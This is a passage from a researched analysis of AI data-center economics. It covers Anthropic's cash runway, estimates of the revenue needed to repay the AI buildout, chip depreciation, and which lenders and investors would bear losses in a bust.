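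If Anthropic's payments are spread evenly within each period, they will total about $82 billion in calendar 2027. Its other costs, such as wages, were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $31 billion a year. If those other costs don't grow, Anthropic would have to pay about $113 billion in 2027.

### How long would Anthropic's money last?

Anthropic would need about $113 billion of revenue in 2027 to break even, two-thirds more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If its other costs grew in line with revenue, it would need about $150 billion. Both figures are high, but its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier.

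| Anthropic in 2027 | Cash used | Runway from $118 billion | Runway from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue reaches $113 billion | about zero | no limit at that rate | no limit at that rate |
| Revenue stays at $68 billion | $45 billion | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Revenue stays at $68 billion and Anthropic keeps all its SpaceXAI capacity | up to $73 billion | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Revenue falls by half | $79 billion | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |

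The third case accounts for Anthropic keeping its SpaceXAI contracts after their fixed periods end, because the $82 billion seems to leave out much of that cost. Nine more months would cost about $28 billion. Anthropic probably wouldn't keep such expensive capacity if its sales had stopped growing, so this case is severe but unlikely.

Even with no revenue, Anthropic could just cover its $113 billion of payments with the $118 billion. No realistic fall in sales would use up that money during 2027. To run out, Anthropic would have to lose most of its customers and also sign large new contracts with payments due immediately.

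### What could go wrong for Anthropic?

Its growth may already be slowing. Peck reports that annualized revenue passed $65 billion in the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, only about 4% more. Companies sometimes calculate annualized revenue from an unusually good month, so growth may not have slowed as much as this suggests. Still, a company that must raise its revenue by two-thirds to break even can't go many quarters with growth this slow. It had also told investors to expect profitable quarters, but the third quarter was unprofitable.

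About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, according to 第一财经. A business that finds a cheaper model can therefore cut its bill within days, while Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments for years.

A dispute with a supplier could also do more damage than its size suggests. Anthropic has disclosed that breaking some commercial contracts could trigger a cross-default clause, which lets lenders demand early repayment if the borrower defaults on a different obligation. Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, so lenders had little to call in then. The clause will matter more if Anthropic draws on its credit lines or borrows from Broadcom, which is another reason not to rely on the undrawn credit in the high estimate.

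These risks become serious after 2027. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion and it raised no new funding, Anthropic would use about $80 billion a year from 2028 because of the second step in its payments. On the low estimate, its money would run out around November 2028, about eight months earlier than the simple runway formula gives. On the high estimate, it would last until mid-2030. Anthropic could delay either date by dropping optional contracts, or bring it closer by signing new ones, such as the second agreement it has been discussing with Nscale. The $118 billion it raised in November roughly equals one year of the payments due after September 2027.

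## Can AI revenue repay the investment?

AI revenue will probably not repay the investment with a 10% return if developers build everything Van Nieuwerburgh projects. That return would require customers to pay about $3.7 trillion a year, and in late 2026 they were paying somewhere between $120 billion and $300 billion. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 80% a year to close that gap by 2032. It has recently grown faster than that, so the target is conceivable. But a fall of about 17% in the price of computing would eliminate the entire return.

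### Where the $3.7 trillion comes from

According to Brown, the September draft says AI revenue must reach $3.7 trillion a year within six years, or roughly 9% of GDP, to earn a 10% return on the investment. The 9% is consistent with a GDP of about $40 trillion in 2032. It gives a sense of scale but is not a true share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of inputs and American data centers also have foreign customers.

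EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that the model's main assumptions are that running costs take half of revenue, computing equipment lasts six years, and the return is "unlevered", meaning it ignores borrowing. The $3.55 trillion is what the data centers must earn each year once they are fully running, not a forecast of sales in 2032.

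The rest of the calculation has to be reconstructed. Suppose an investor buys something that lasts *n* years and wants a yearly return of *r*. The equal yearly payment that returns the money with that profit is:

payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

To earn a 10% annual return, $100 of equipment that lasts five years has to bring in about $26 a year, and $100 of buildings that last 20 years about $12. If two-thirds of the $10.3 trillion is equipment and one-third is buildings, the equipment has to bring in $1.8 trillion a year and the buildings $0.4 trillion. The total is $2.2 trillion a year before electricity, staff and other running costs.

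| Life of the chips | Cash needed per year | Revenue, if running costs take half | Revenue, if they take two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.2 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 5 years | $2.2 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $6.6 trillion |
| 6 years | $2.0 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $5.9 trillion |
| 8 years | $1.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

The figure in the six-year row is slightly above the paper's $3.7 trillion, probably because some of the $10.3 trillion goes to campuses that open after 2032. Otherwise, the method seems close to Van Nieuwerburgh's. In the October version, the revenue needed rises by 61%, from $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion, if equipment lasts only three years. The same change raises the reconstructed figure by 60%.

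These payments also cover the eventual replacement of the chips, which the $10.3 trillion leaves out.

It is unclear whether the $3.7 trillion is what AI firms pay for computing or what users pay for AI. On the paper's assumptions, the 200 MW model campus needs revenue of about $3.2 billion a year. Anthropic's contract with Nscale works out at almost exactly that price. If the $3.7 trillion is what AI firms pay for computing, current prices are high enough. But Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter. If every AI firm spent the same share, users would have to pay $6.4 trillion to cover $3.7 trillion of computing.

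### How other estimates compare

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia has been publishing a simpler calculation since 2023. The latest version, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), annualizes Nvidia's projected fourth-quarter data center sales and doubles them to include everything else in a data center. It then doubles the result to give the cloud company and the AI firm a combined margin of 50%. This comes to $1.5 trillion, up from $200 billion in September 2023. Doubling the hyperscalers' 2026 data center spending of about $750 billion gives the same answer.

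The $1.5 trillion is the total that customers must pay over the life of one year's equipment. Spread over five years, it comes to $300 billion a year, which is the figure to compare with annual revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, applied to the same $750 billion, give a similar figure of about $290 billion a year. Cahn puts the total for everything built since the launch of ChatGPT at roughly $3 trillion. He expects the Nvidia shortcut to become less reliable because it misses other companies' chips and the rising price of memory.

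Robert Bittencourt of the investment firm Apollo estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $7 billion a year to run, including depreciation (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). Users have to pay $20 billion a year for it, because cloud companies, model developers and application makers all need a margin. Apollo expects roughly 100 GW by the end of 2028, which would require $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion a year in revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.7 trillion for 183 GW is also about $20 billion per gigawatt.

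The consulting firm Bain has the highest figure. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, argues that higher productivity alone will not justify the investment and that AI must create new sources of growth. The $6 trillion is annual revenue in 2031. Existing applications could supply $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of it, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*, and new products, autonomous systems and robots would have to supply the rest. (The magazine's summary wrongly describes the smaller amount as today's revenue.)

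Bain's total is about four times the $1.5 trillion a year that AI spending is approaching, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*. That ratio would fit a company that spends a quarter of its sales on capital investment, and it is stricter than Van Nieuwerburgh's. Judge notes in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* that Bain's previous estimate was $2 trillion by 2030. The estimate tripled in about a year, which suggests that it mostly follows the industry's spending plans.

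Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, gives by far the lowest estimate of the revenue AI needs, nearly $780 billion by 2030. He calculates that it will get $660 billion, which would leave investors with a return of about 4%, roughly what they could earn from long-term US government bonds without taking the risk. But on Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, $780 billion a year would repay only about $2 trillion of capital, and the five hyperscalers will probably spend more than that over 2025–2027 alone. Zandi must be counting less capital or assuming higher margins, so he may be underestimating the shortfall.

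All of these requirements shrink if developers build less. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the 98 GW implied by BloombergNEF's forecast would need about $2 trillion a year. If the industry slowed in time, it could therefore earn a decent return on a smaller buildout.

### How much are customers paying now?

AI companies are some of each other's largest customers, so adding up their sales counts the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays $100 to a startup for a legal assistant. The startup pays Anthropic $50 for the model behind it, and Anthropic pays Amazon $29 for computing. The three suppliers report $179 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry.

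UBS's forecast for AI revenue almost certainly includes sales of chips and other equipment. That equipment is a cost of the buildout, so revenue from selling it can't also repay the investment. UBS expects AI revenue to grow 30% a year for six years and pass $3.1 trillion by 2030, which is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's target. That growth rate implies revenue of about $640 billion in 2024, yet according to Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, revenue from end users was only tens of billions of dollars a year at the start of 2026.

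A safer minimum is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $120 billion a year in late 2026. This leaves out other model developers, the hyperscalers' own AI products and application makers' markups on the models they resell. Activant Capital (2026), a venture investor, found that AI startups' annualized revenue rose from $5 billion to $47 billion in a year. Adding that to the minimum would count some revenue twice, because many startups pay much of their income to model developers. Apollo's figures imply total AI revenue of around $300 billion, a reasonable upper estimate.

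The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow each year from either starting point.

| Requirement | From $120 billion | From $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Zandi: $780 billion in 2030 | 60% | 27% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh: $3.7 trillion in 2032 | 77% | 52% |
| Bain: $6 trillion in 2031 | 119% | 82% |
| Apollo: $1.5–2 trillion at the end of 2028 | 250–310% | 130–160% |

Bittencourt thinks recent growth makes even Apollo's target achievable, though that growth gets harder to sustain as revenue rises. Anthropic's growth over the past year supports this view, but growth at both leading firms slowed in the autumn.

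Revenue is probably too low even for what companies have already bought. The five hyperscalers' capital spending for 2025 and 2026 is about $1.2 trillion. If it were all for AI, repaying it would take about $470 billion a year in revenue on Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions. Some of the spending is for other purposes, and many of the new data centers have not opened, so the current shortfall is smaller than the gap between revenue and $470 billion. Revenue would need several more years of fast growth to catch up with construction, which is also speeding up.

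Consumer subscriptions won't be enough to repay the investment. PIMCO, the bond manager, calculated that 4.9 billion users, more than half the people on Earth, would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year if each paid $20 a month. To reach $3.7 trillion, each would have to pay $63 a month. Most of the money has to come from businesses, which will pay only if AI saves or earns them more than it costs.

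Ivezic (2026) estimates in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* that AI firms need $2.5 trillion a year in revenue, equivalent to either 25 million or 250 million jobs depending on how much of AI's value they keep. The range makes sense if a job costs an employer about $100,000 a year. AI firms would then need to do the work of 25 million people if they charged the full $100,000 per job, or 250 million if they could charge only $10,000. More competition between AI firms would push them toward the lower price.

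### How long do the chips earn money?

A chip can keep working long after it has lost most of its value. Its owner will run it as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and space, but it has to earn far more than that to repay its purchase price. Lenders usually assume that chips last six years, as does Van Nieuwerburgh. Judge, who studies finance at the University of California, Berkeley, considers them effectively unusable after three to five.

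Recent evidence favors the longer estimate. CoreWeave told investors that it had signed a contract into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020, according to the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives. The Information quotes a CoreWeave executive making a similar point about the A100 and the older V100. CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it has a strong incentive to promote their value, but a contract that runs until nine years after the chip's introduction is hard to dismiss. SemiAnalysis also found that rents had risen, with a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 costing 40% more than at the low point in October 2025.

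However, customers are paying for old chips during a shortage. New chips produce far more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) with the same electricity. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can generate 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year earlier. Once there are enough Blackwells, no company short of electricity will want to run older A100s unless they are very cheap.

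How long a chip lasts also matters less than how its rent changes over time. With level rent, $100 of chips has to earn $23 a year for six years to return 10%. If the rent instead falls by 20% a year, the chips have to earn $35 in the first year. An owner who budgets for $23 a year and then sees rents fall at that rate will lose money, even if the chips work for all six years.

### What oversupply would do to prices

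Van Nieuwerburgh's prediction of an eventual glut implies such a slide. In property, high rents encourage many developers to build at once, and years later the finished buildings all open into the same market. "I don't see why this time is different," he told reporters, according to Brown. In a passage that EconoTimes quotes, he also warns that today's shortage is a poor guide to prices after the data centers now under construction open.

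In the September scenario, running costs take half of the $3.7 trillion in annual revenue, leaving about $1.9 trillion for investors. They need roughly $1.2 trillion a year to recover their money over the life of the assets. If running costs stay the same, a 17% fall in prices would eliminate the other $0.6 trillion, which is their profit. A 30% fall would leave them with about $0.7 trillion, well short of the $1.2 trillion they need.

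This concerns the price of a gigawatt of computing. The price of AI itself can fall much further without harm. If chips produce ten times as many tokens per watt and each token costs 90% less, a full data center earns as much as before. That is roughly how the industry has cut prices and still raised revenue. SemiAnalysis reports widening margins at several companies that run models for others. The danger is that prices could fall faster than efficiency improves, as they would if many half-empty data centers competed for the same customers.

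AI firms may also find it hard to keep prices up. In a November conversation published in Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Jason Furman said that customers can easily switch between models, unlike social network users, who need to be where everyone else is. He added that older models are good enough for most purposes, so improvements to the best models matter to fewer and fewer users. Zandi expects revenue to lag for similar reasons, and because businesses need time to fit AI into their work.

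Krugman found today's share prices hard to understand, because the biggest spenders in the internet boom captured little of the gain. Jared Bernstein, another economist in the conversation, called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity substantially. AI could do so and still be a bubble, because competition among AI firms could give customers most of the benefit.

Furman was less sure. He had called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have since risen about 2,000%. He also noted that even a small chance of Anthropic dominating the economy could justify its share price. A 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion, for example, is worth $1 trillion today. This can be a good argument for buying shares in one company, but it is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the AI firms cannot all dominate the economy. It also doesn't justify lending to them, because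 lenders receive only their interest if the company succeeds.

### What do the companies' own plans imply?

The strongest theoretical case for optimism is that managers with good information are investing enormous sums, so they presumably expect AI to become much more productive. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates the productivity gain that this spending implies.

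They estimate that the five hyperscalers' capex will rise from $155 billion in 2022 to about $1.09 trillion in 2027. In their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. The amount of capital it wants is then:

desired capital = productivity × [α × Ω ÷ (*r* + *δ*)]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here α measures how much capital contributes to output, *r* is the required return and *δ* is the rate of depreciation. Ω is 1 if no further jump in productivity is possible and larger if one is. If only productivity jumps, the expression in brackets stays the same and desired capital rises in proportion. An economist can therefore estimate the jump from investment data without knowing the required return. Wachter and Wachter find that productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

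That increase alone would add five percentage points to GDP growth by 2030 and make AI 8% of the economy. Studies that add up the individual tasks AI can perform find much smaller effects. A well-known one, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, found a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. If both happen, GDP grows by an additional 58 percentage points by 2030 and AI becomes 39% of the economy.

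The 8% is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 9%, although one measures output and the other sales. By both calculations, AI has to become one of the largest industries in the country for the investment to pay off, but it does not need to transform the whole economy.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes managers are right on average. It shows what they would have to believe for their spending to be sensible, so it cannot also be evidence that the spending is sensible. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) raises the alternative, that the spending could turn out to be the largest misallocation of capital in history. Companies may also be investing to avoid falling behind one another, as in the BIS model of the investment race. Part of each company's expected profit would then be taken from its rivals, and an improvement of less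 than 2.7-fold across the whole sector would explain the same spending.

Google and Meta provide more direct evidence, because they have already put AI into services with billions of users. Activant Capital argues that the extra revenue has justified their spending almost immediately. A count of AI sales would leave this revenue out. If better-targeted advertising raised a company's $200 billion of annual sales by 10%, the company would gain $20 billion a year with little extra selling cost. But a single gigawatt of capacity has to earn that much. Such gains could pay for a good part of the capacity the hyperscalers use themselves and still fall far short of paying for 183 GW.

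### Speculative growth

In Caballero's model (*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, 2026), AI share prices can be justified, but only while investors collectively keep believing in them. He argues that it is therefore too simple to ask whether the prices are justified or a bubble.

The model uses Tobin's *q*, the market value of a company's capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If a data center costs $100 to build and the stock market values it at $130, *q* is 1.3 and building another one is profitable. If investors become optimistic, *q* rises, companies build more, and AI takes over work that people used to do. Income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. As savings grow, investors eventually accept lower returns, which justifies the high prices that started the process.

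Normally, the profit from each additional machine falls as companies build more of them, which would end the boom early. Caballero assumes that AI works more like additional labor than additional machinery, making the rest of the economy's equipment more useful. This would keep the return on new capital from falling until AI has taken over all the tasks it can.

The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital and high interest rates or a great deal of AI capital and low rates. Investors can be rational in both cases. If they lose confidence while the economy is moving toward the high-capital outcome, *q* drops, companies stop building, the extra savings never appear, and the economy returns to the low-capital outcome. Widespread pessimism can thus be self-fulfilling. If AI is productive enough, however, the low-capital outcome is no longer possible, even if investors lose confidence.

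Faster obsolescence has the opposite effect and can make the high-capital outcome impossible. The payment formula illustrates why. At a 10% required return, $100 of chips would have to earn $23 a year if they lasted six years and $40 if they lasted three. Lowering the required return to 6% would reduce the six-year figure from $23 to $20. A lower required return helps a 20-year building much more than it helps a chip, and about two-thirds of the AI investment is computing equipment.

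The model is hard to test while the boom lasts. It predicts that interest rates stay high during the early years of construction and fall later. Long-term rates were high in 2026, but the government was also borrowing about $2 trillion a year, which would have pushed them up anyway.

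## Who would bear the losses if the money stopped?

Shareholders in AI-related companies would lose far more than anyone else. Among lenders, private credit funds would probably take the first losses, which would fall on the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in the funds. Banks have also lent a great deal, but they usually have first claim on repayment. A bust would therefore probably look more like 2001 than 2008, although estimates of bank lending are too rough to be sure.

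### From a missed payment to a pension fund

If an AI firm rented the whole 200 MW model campus from a cloud company for $3.2 billion a year and then stopped paying, the cloud company would take the first loss, because it would still owe the landlord rent. For Amazon, $3.2 billion is about 2% of a year's operating cash flow. The landlord and its lenders would lose nothing, and Amazon's shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits.

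The loss spreads beyond the cloud company only if that company also stops paying rent, either because it fails or because its lease lets it leave. Of the five hyperscalers, Oracle is the most likely to get into that much trouble, because it depends heavily on OpenAI.

Suppose this happens and the landlord has to sell. The building and its power equipment cost $2.6 billion, of which the landlord borrowed 75%, or $1.95 billion. Half of the loan came from a bank with first claim on the property, and half from a private credit fund that gets paid only after the bank. The fund borrowed half of its money from a second bank. On the podcast, as translated by 许, Van Nieuwerburgh also put leverage in the private credit industry at about 50%.

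| Who loses | Fall in the building's value before they lose anything |
|---|---|
| Landlord | none |
| Investors in the private credit fund | 25% |
| Bank that lent to the fund | 44% |
| Bank that lent against the building | 63% |

If the building sold for $1.6 billion, the landlord would lose its entire $650 million and the fund would lose $350 million. Both banks would get all their money back, but the fund's investors would lose nearly three-quarters of what they had put into this loan.

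The bank that lent to the fund has less protection here than the bank that lent against the building. A real fund makes many loans, which protects its bank as long as the loans don't all fail together. Some may offset each other, because software companies are probably most at risk if AI does very well, while data center loans are most at risk if it disappoints. Private credit funds had lent more than $500 billion to software companies by the end of 2025.

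If a pension plan loses money in the fund, it still owes the same pensions, so the employer, its workers or, for a public plan, taxpayers may have to contribute more. But members can't all withdraw their pensions at once, so the plan has years to recover. If 1% of its assets were in funds that lost three-quarters of their value, it would lose 0.75% of its assets.

An insurer's own capital absorbs losses before its policyholders suffer any, but several of its investments may depend on the same company. It might own Meta's bonds, Hyperion's bonds and a stake in a fund that has lent to another of Meta's landlords. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned in March that this kind of borrowing was increasing insurers' and private credit funds' exposure to hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

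Anthropic's chip leases involve a shorter chain of companies, with a guarantee from Broadcom in place of a cloud company. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago, writes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that this guarantee is weakest when it would be needed, because Broadcom's own credit depends on selling AI chips. He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of 2008, which had guaranteed more mortgage debt than they could pay when many borrowers defaulted together. If several AI firms failed at once, lenders would also be selling used chips at the same time, which would lower resale prices and increase the shortfalls Broadcom had to cover.

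Taxpayers could lose money even without a government bailout. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax or offer cheap electricity, so if a campus closed early, the state would already have given up much of the revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh said on the podcast that some states have recently begun to withdraw these benefits.

### How much debt is there, and who holds it?

Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count is that investors and banks have provided about $1.4 trillion of debt to structures like Hyperion's, with banks holding $700 billion to $800 billion of it. Chicago Booth gives a lower set of figures from Hepp's working paper:

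| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans to data centers and other projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Loans secured by chips and other assets | $35 billion |

These add up to about $1.07 trillion, but nearly half of that is bonds the hyperscalers issued. Without those, the total is $545 billion, which is less than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the banks alone hold.

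His figure looks high for loans on American data center buildings. At the paper's prices, buildings and power equipment cost $13 billion per GW, so loans for 75% of that would be just under $10 billion per GW. At that rate, $1.4 trillion would finance about 144 GW, but his March draft put US capacity at about 50 GW, with 36 GW under construction. The count could include loans against chips, loans for foreign projects, or money that lenders have promised but not yet paid out. Hepp's figures are probably too low, because he leaves out support from suppliers, which he could not measure reliably. His private credit figure is also an estimate.

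The difference matters most for the banks. If they hold $750 billion of this debt, it is a significant business for them, and a large loss would leave them less able to lend to anyone else. If they hold a fraction of Hepp's $545 billion, they could probably absorb even a severe loss without much effect on other borrowers.

### Would it resemble 2001 or 2008?

Van Nieuwerburgh says regulators lack the measurements to tell whether a bust would spare the banks, as in 2001, or damage them, as in 2008. The outcome depends mainly on how much of their own money the lenders have at risk and whether the people who fund them can demand repayment.

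Banks fund about 90% of their assets with deposits and other debt, so a 10% loss on everything a bank owns would wipe out its equity. The same loss would cost investors in a private credit fund a fifth of their money if the fund financed half its assets with debt. A loan is less dangerous to the financial system when a fund holds it than when a bank does, but banks lend to these funds and so still bear some of the risk.

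Maturity mismatch means funding a long-term asset with short-term debt. Suppose an investment vehicle owns $100 million of 30-year mortgages and finances $95 million of that with 30-day loans. If lenders become nervous and refuse to renew the loans, the vehicle has to sell the mortgages within a month. If buyers offer only $85 million, it fails and its lenders lose $10 million, even if every homeowner would have kept paying. The sale also lowers the price of similar mortgages, which makes lenders nervous about other vehicles that hold them.

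Hyperion, like most of the data center deals Van Nieuwerburgh has examined, largely avoids this problem. Its bondholders cannot demand their money before 2049, so they cannot start a run. They can sell their bonds, perhaps at a loss, but Hyperion does not have to sell anything. *Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026), a BIS bulletin, also finds that long-term debt is financing a growing share of AI investment.

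In a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also contrasts the AI buildout with the technology bubble of the 1990s. He argues that the bubble relied on the stock market and short-term bank credit, both fragile in a downturn, and that the buildout's financing is structured differently (Slok, 2026). Apollo earns money from this kind of lending, including the first of Anthropic's chip deals, so he is not neutral. But his argument about short-term credit matches that of Van Nieuwerburgh, who has no such interest.

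However, Hepp finds that the roughly $250 billion of project loans typically mature much sooner than the hyperscalers' bonds. A developer with a three-year loan on a building that will last 20 years has to refinance in three years. If the building's value has fallen from $100 million to $80 million by then, and lenders still offer 75% of the value, the developer can borrow only $60 million to replace the original $75 million loan. The developer then has to find the other $15 million or give up the building, even if the tenant has paid every month's rent.

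US Treasury policy could make this worse. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies issue medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones to reduce pressure on the government bond market, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*. That might help the Treasury borrow more cheaply, but AI companies would have to refinance more often, possibly during a slump.

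Brian Judge is more worried about a run. In an article carried by interest.co.nz, he argues that credit now comes less from banks than from bond markets, securitization and other lenders, and that doubts about credit quality could cut off these lenders' short-term funding, as in 2007. They would then have to sell assets as prices fell, and the Federal Reserve would come under great pressure to support data center debt. Such a run could hit funds and other lenders that rely on short-term credit lines. It is much less likely for Hyperion's bonds, and Hepp says many AI infrastructure lenders don't rely heavily on short-term money.

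The BIS has become more pessimistic during 2026. In January its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* called the risks to financial stability moderate. By June, the BIS was warning in its annual report that an AI bust could disrupt credit as severely as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). One concern was that circular financing could lead to "the same asset being pledged multiple times", so several lenders might rely on the same collateral. Wu (2026) reports in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* that the BIS also expected a downturn to be fast, because much of the money comes from loosely regulated private credit.

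Hepp expects a slower decline. Private loans rarely trade and lenders can renegotiate them in private, so losses might emerge over years as refinancing fails and funds lower their valuations. Both could be right about different markets, since share prices and the supply of new loans can fall within days, while losses on existing private loans would take much longer to become clear. That delay would still do harm, because lenders who don't know their losses are often reluctant to make new loans.

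### How large could the losses be?

Hepp's stress test starts with AI-linked shares losing $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. He chose this figure to illustrate a bad case, not as a forecast. He thought demand could change quickly because of two events in July. A Chinese laboratory released a free model almost as good as the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models.

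He then asks how the fall would affect each kind of debt. Strong companies would mostly pay higher interest on new bonds and keep repaying old ones. Borrowers who had pledged shares could quickly breach limits on the size of their loans relative to their collateral. Lenders who take chips and similar assets as collateral would revalue them and lend less against them. A project loan would get into trouble if the tenant's credit weakened, or if the borrower broke a loan condition or had to refinance at a bad time.

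Credit losses would be $60 billion to $140 billion, around 1% of the loss on shares. If the hyperscalers repaid all their own bonds, the losses would equal 11% to 26% of Hepp's other $545 billion. Private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds would take the first permanent losses. Their investors are mainly pension plans and endowments, but also include insurers owned by private equity firms, and individuals who invest in listed or unlisted lending companies. Traditional insurers and pension funds that hold senior securities would lose less, though the market value of those securities could fall sharply for a time.

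That result depends on Hepp's estimate of the amount of debt. With Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $1.4 trillion, the same loss rates would give losses of about $150 billion to $360 billion. If banks held half the debt and lost at the same rate as other lenders, they would lose up to $180 billion. Their losses should be lower than that because senior lenders are repaid first. US banks have more than $2 trillion of equity in total, so the industry could absorb a $180 billion loss, but a few banks might not be able to absorb their share if they held most of the loans.

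The stress test also excludes support from suppliers and about $675 billion of leases that the hyperscalers have signed but that have not yet started. A hyperscaler that had to honor many of these commitments during a slump would have less money for its bondholders, even though the commitments are not loans. The test does not give a probability for the fall in share prices either.

Like Hepp's study, the European Central Bank's simulation for the euro area points to institutions other than banks bearing most of the strain. According to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, a severe shock to global private credit would cause only limited direct losses at the region's financial institutions, but the wider effects would be larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds. The simulation is a broader test than Hepp's because it covered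 all private credit, not only loans to AI companies.

Many pension plans would lose more on the shares they own than on the loans. A plan with 10% of its assets in AI-linked shares would lose 5% of its assets if those shares halved in value. Shareholders also lost far more than banks did in the telecom bust. A fall of $10 trillion or more in share values would also make households poorer and less willing to spend, which could hurt the economy even if every bank remained sound.

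The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the financial risks of the AI buildout may extend beyond a sudden fall in share prices to significant long-term structural shifts. The Kansas City Fed also warns of risks to debt markets. The clearest sign of such a shift is that AI-related companies now issue about 10% of new investment-grade bonds. If that continued for many years, their bonds would eventually make up about a tenth of a broad bond fund. A 20% fall in the price of those bonds would then cost the fund about 2% of its value, which would be a bad year for a cautious investor but not a disastrous one.

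### Are data centers still a defensive investment?

Data center property trusts now give a pension fund much less protection in a stock market crash because their beta has risen from about 0.5 to about 1. A 30% fall in the market would typically take 15% off a share with a beta of 0.5 and 30% off one with a beta of 1.

The estimate in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft uses monthly returns from January 2018 to December 2025. He calculates beta for each 36-month period, after subtracting the return on Treasury bills and allowing for changes in Treasury bond prices and four other influences on share returns, such as company size. These adjustments make it less likely that the rise in beta simply reflects higher interest rates.

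He then splits the market into AI companies and all others. Over the last three years, data center shares moved as closely with the others as with the AI companies. He concludes that data center shares are a poor hedge against AI-related risk. They also seem to offer little diversification from the rest of the market, so a pension fund could lose on its data centers and its ordinary shares in the same month.

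Each estimate uses only 36 monthly observations, and the earliest estimates include 2020, when the pandemic hurt many businesses but increased demand for online services. Data centers may have looked unusually safe then, which would exaggerate the later rise in beta. A beta of 1 is the market average, so these trusts now carry about as much market risk as the average share. That is a problem mainly for investors who bought them expecting something safer.

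### What were lenders signaling in late 2026?

By late 2026, lenders were still financing AI projects but distinguishing more sharply between borrowers. The largest companies could borrow very large amounts. The five hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. In October, Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* blamed this borrowing for higher interest rates across the bond market. The companies' borrowing can hardly be the only cause, since the government was also borrowing heavily and inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target.

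In August, the Council on Foreign Relations podcast reported that almost 40% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought hyperscalers' capital spending was the most likely cause of a panic in debt markets. The result doesn't show how likely they thought a panic was.

In the autumn, Blackstone told investors that Anthropic might receive a speculative-grade rating, and S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative. But lenders would still finance most of the cost of chips when a financially strong company backed the deal. In November, CoreWeave was preparing a loan secured by a Meta contract and expected to pay 7–7.5% interest. That rate reflects Meta's credit as much as CoreWeave's, and weaker borrowers would have to pay more.

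Anthropic's listing in November helped its lenders, because the new shareholders' money would absorb losses before theirs. But the market still had doubts about Anthropic's debt, and a few days later investment managers still expected a rating of BB. The listing shows that investors were eager to own shares in a leading AI company, but it is little evidence that they would lend to a smaller computing provider without a guarantee. A large unguaranteed loan to a company such as Nscale would be a better sign that credit had eased.

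### Changing the accounting rules

Van Nieuwerburgh's first proposal is that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, reconsider when a company must record an obligation and when it must include another entity's debts in its accounts. Revised rules could require a company to record the expected cost of obligations such as Meta's at Hyperion. Suppose renewing the lease would cost Meta $10 billion in rent and leaving would cost $6 billion under the guarantee. With a 60% chance of renewal, the expected cost is $8.4 billion, all of which Meta could leave off its balance sheet under the current rules as he describes them.

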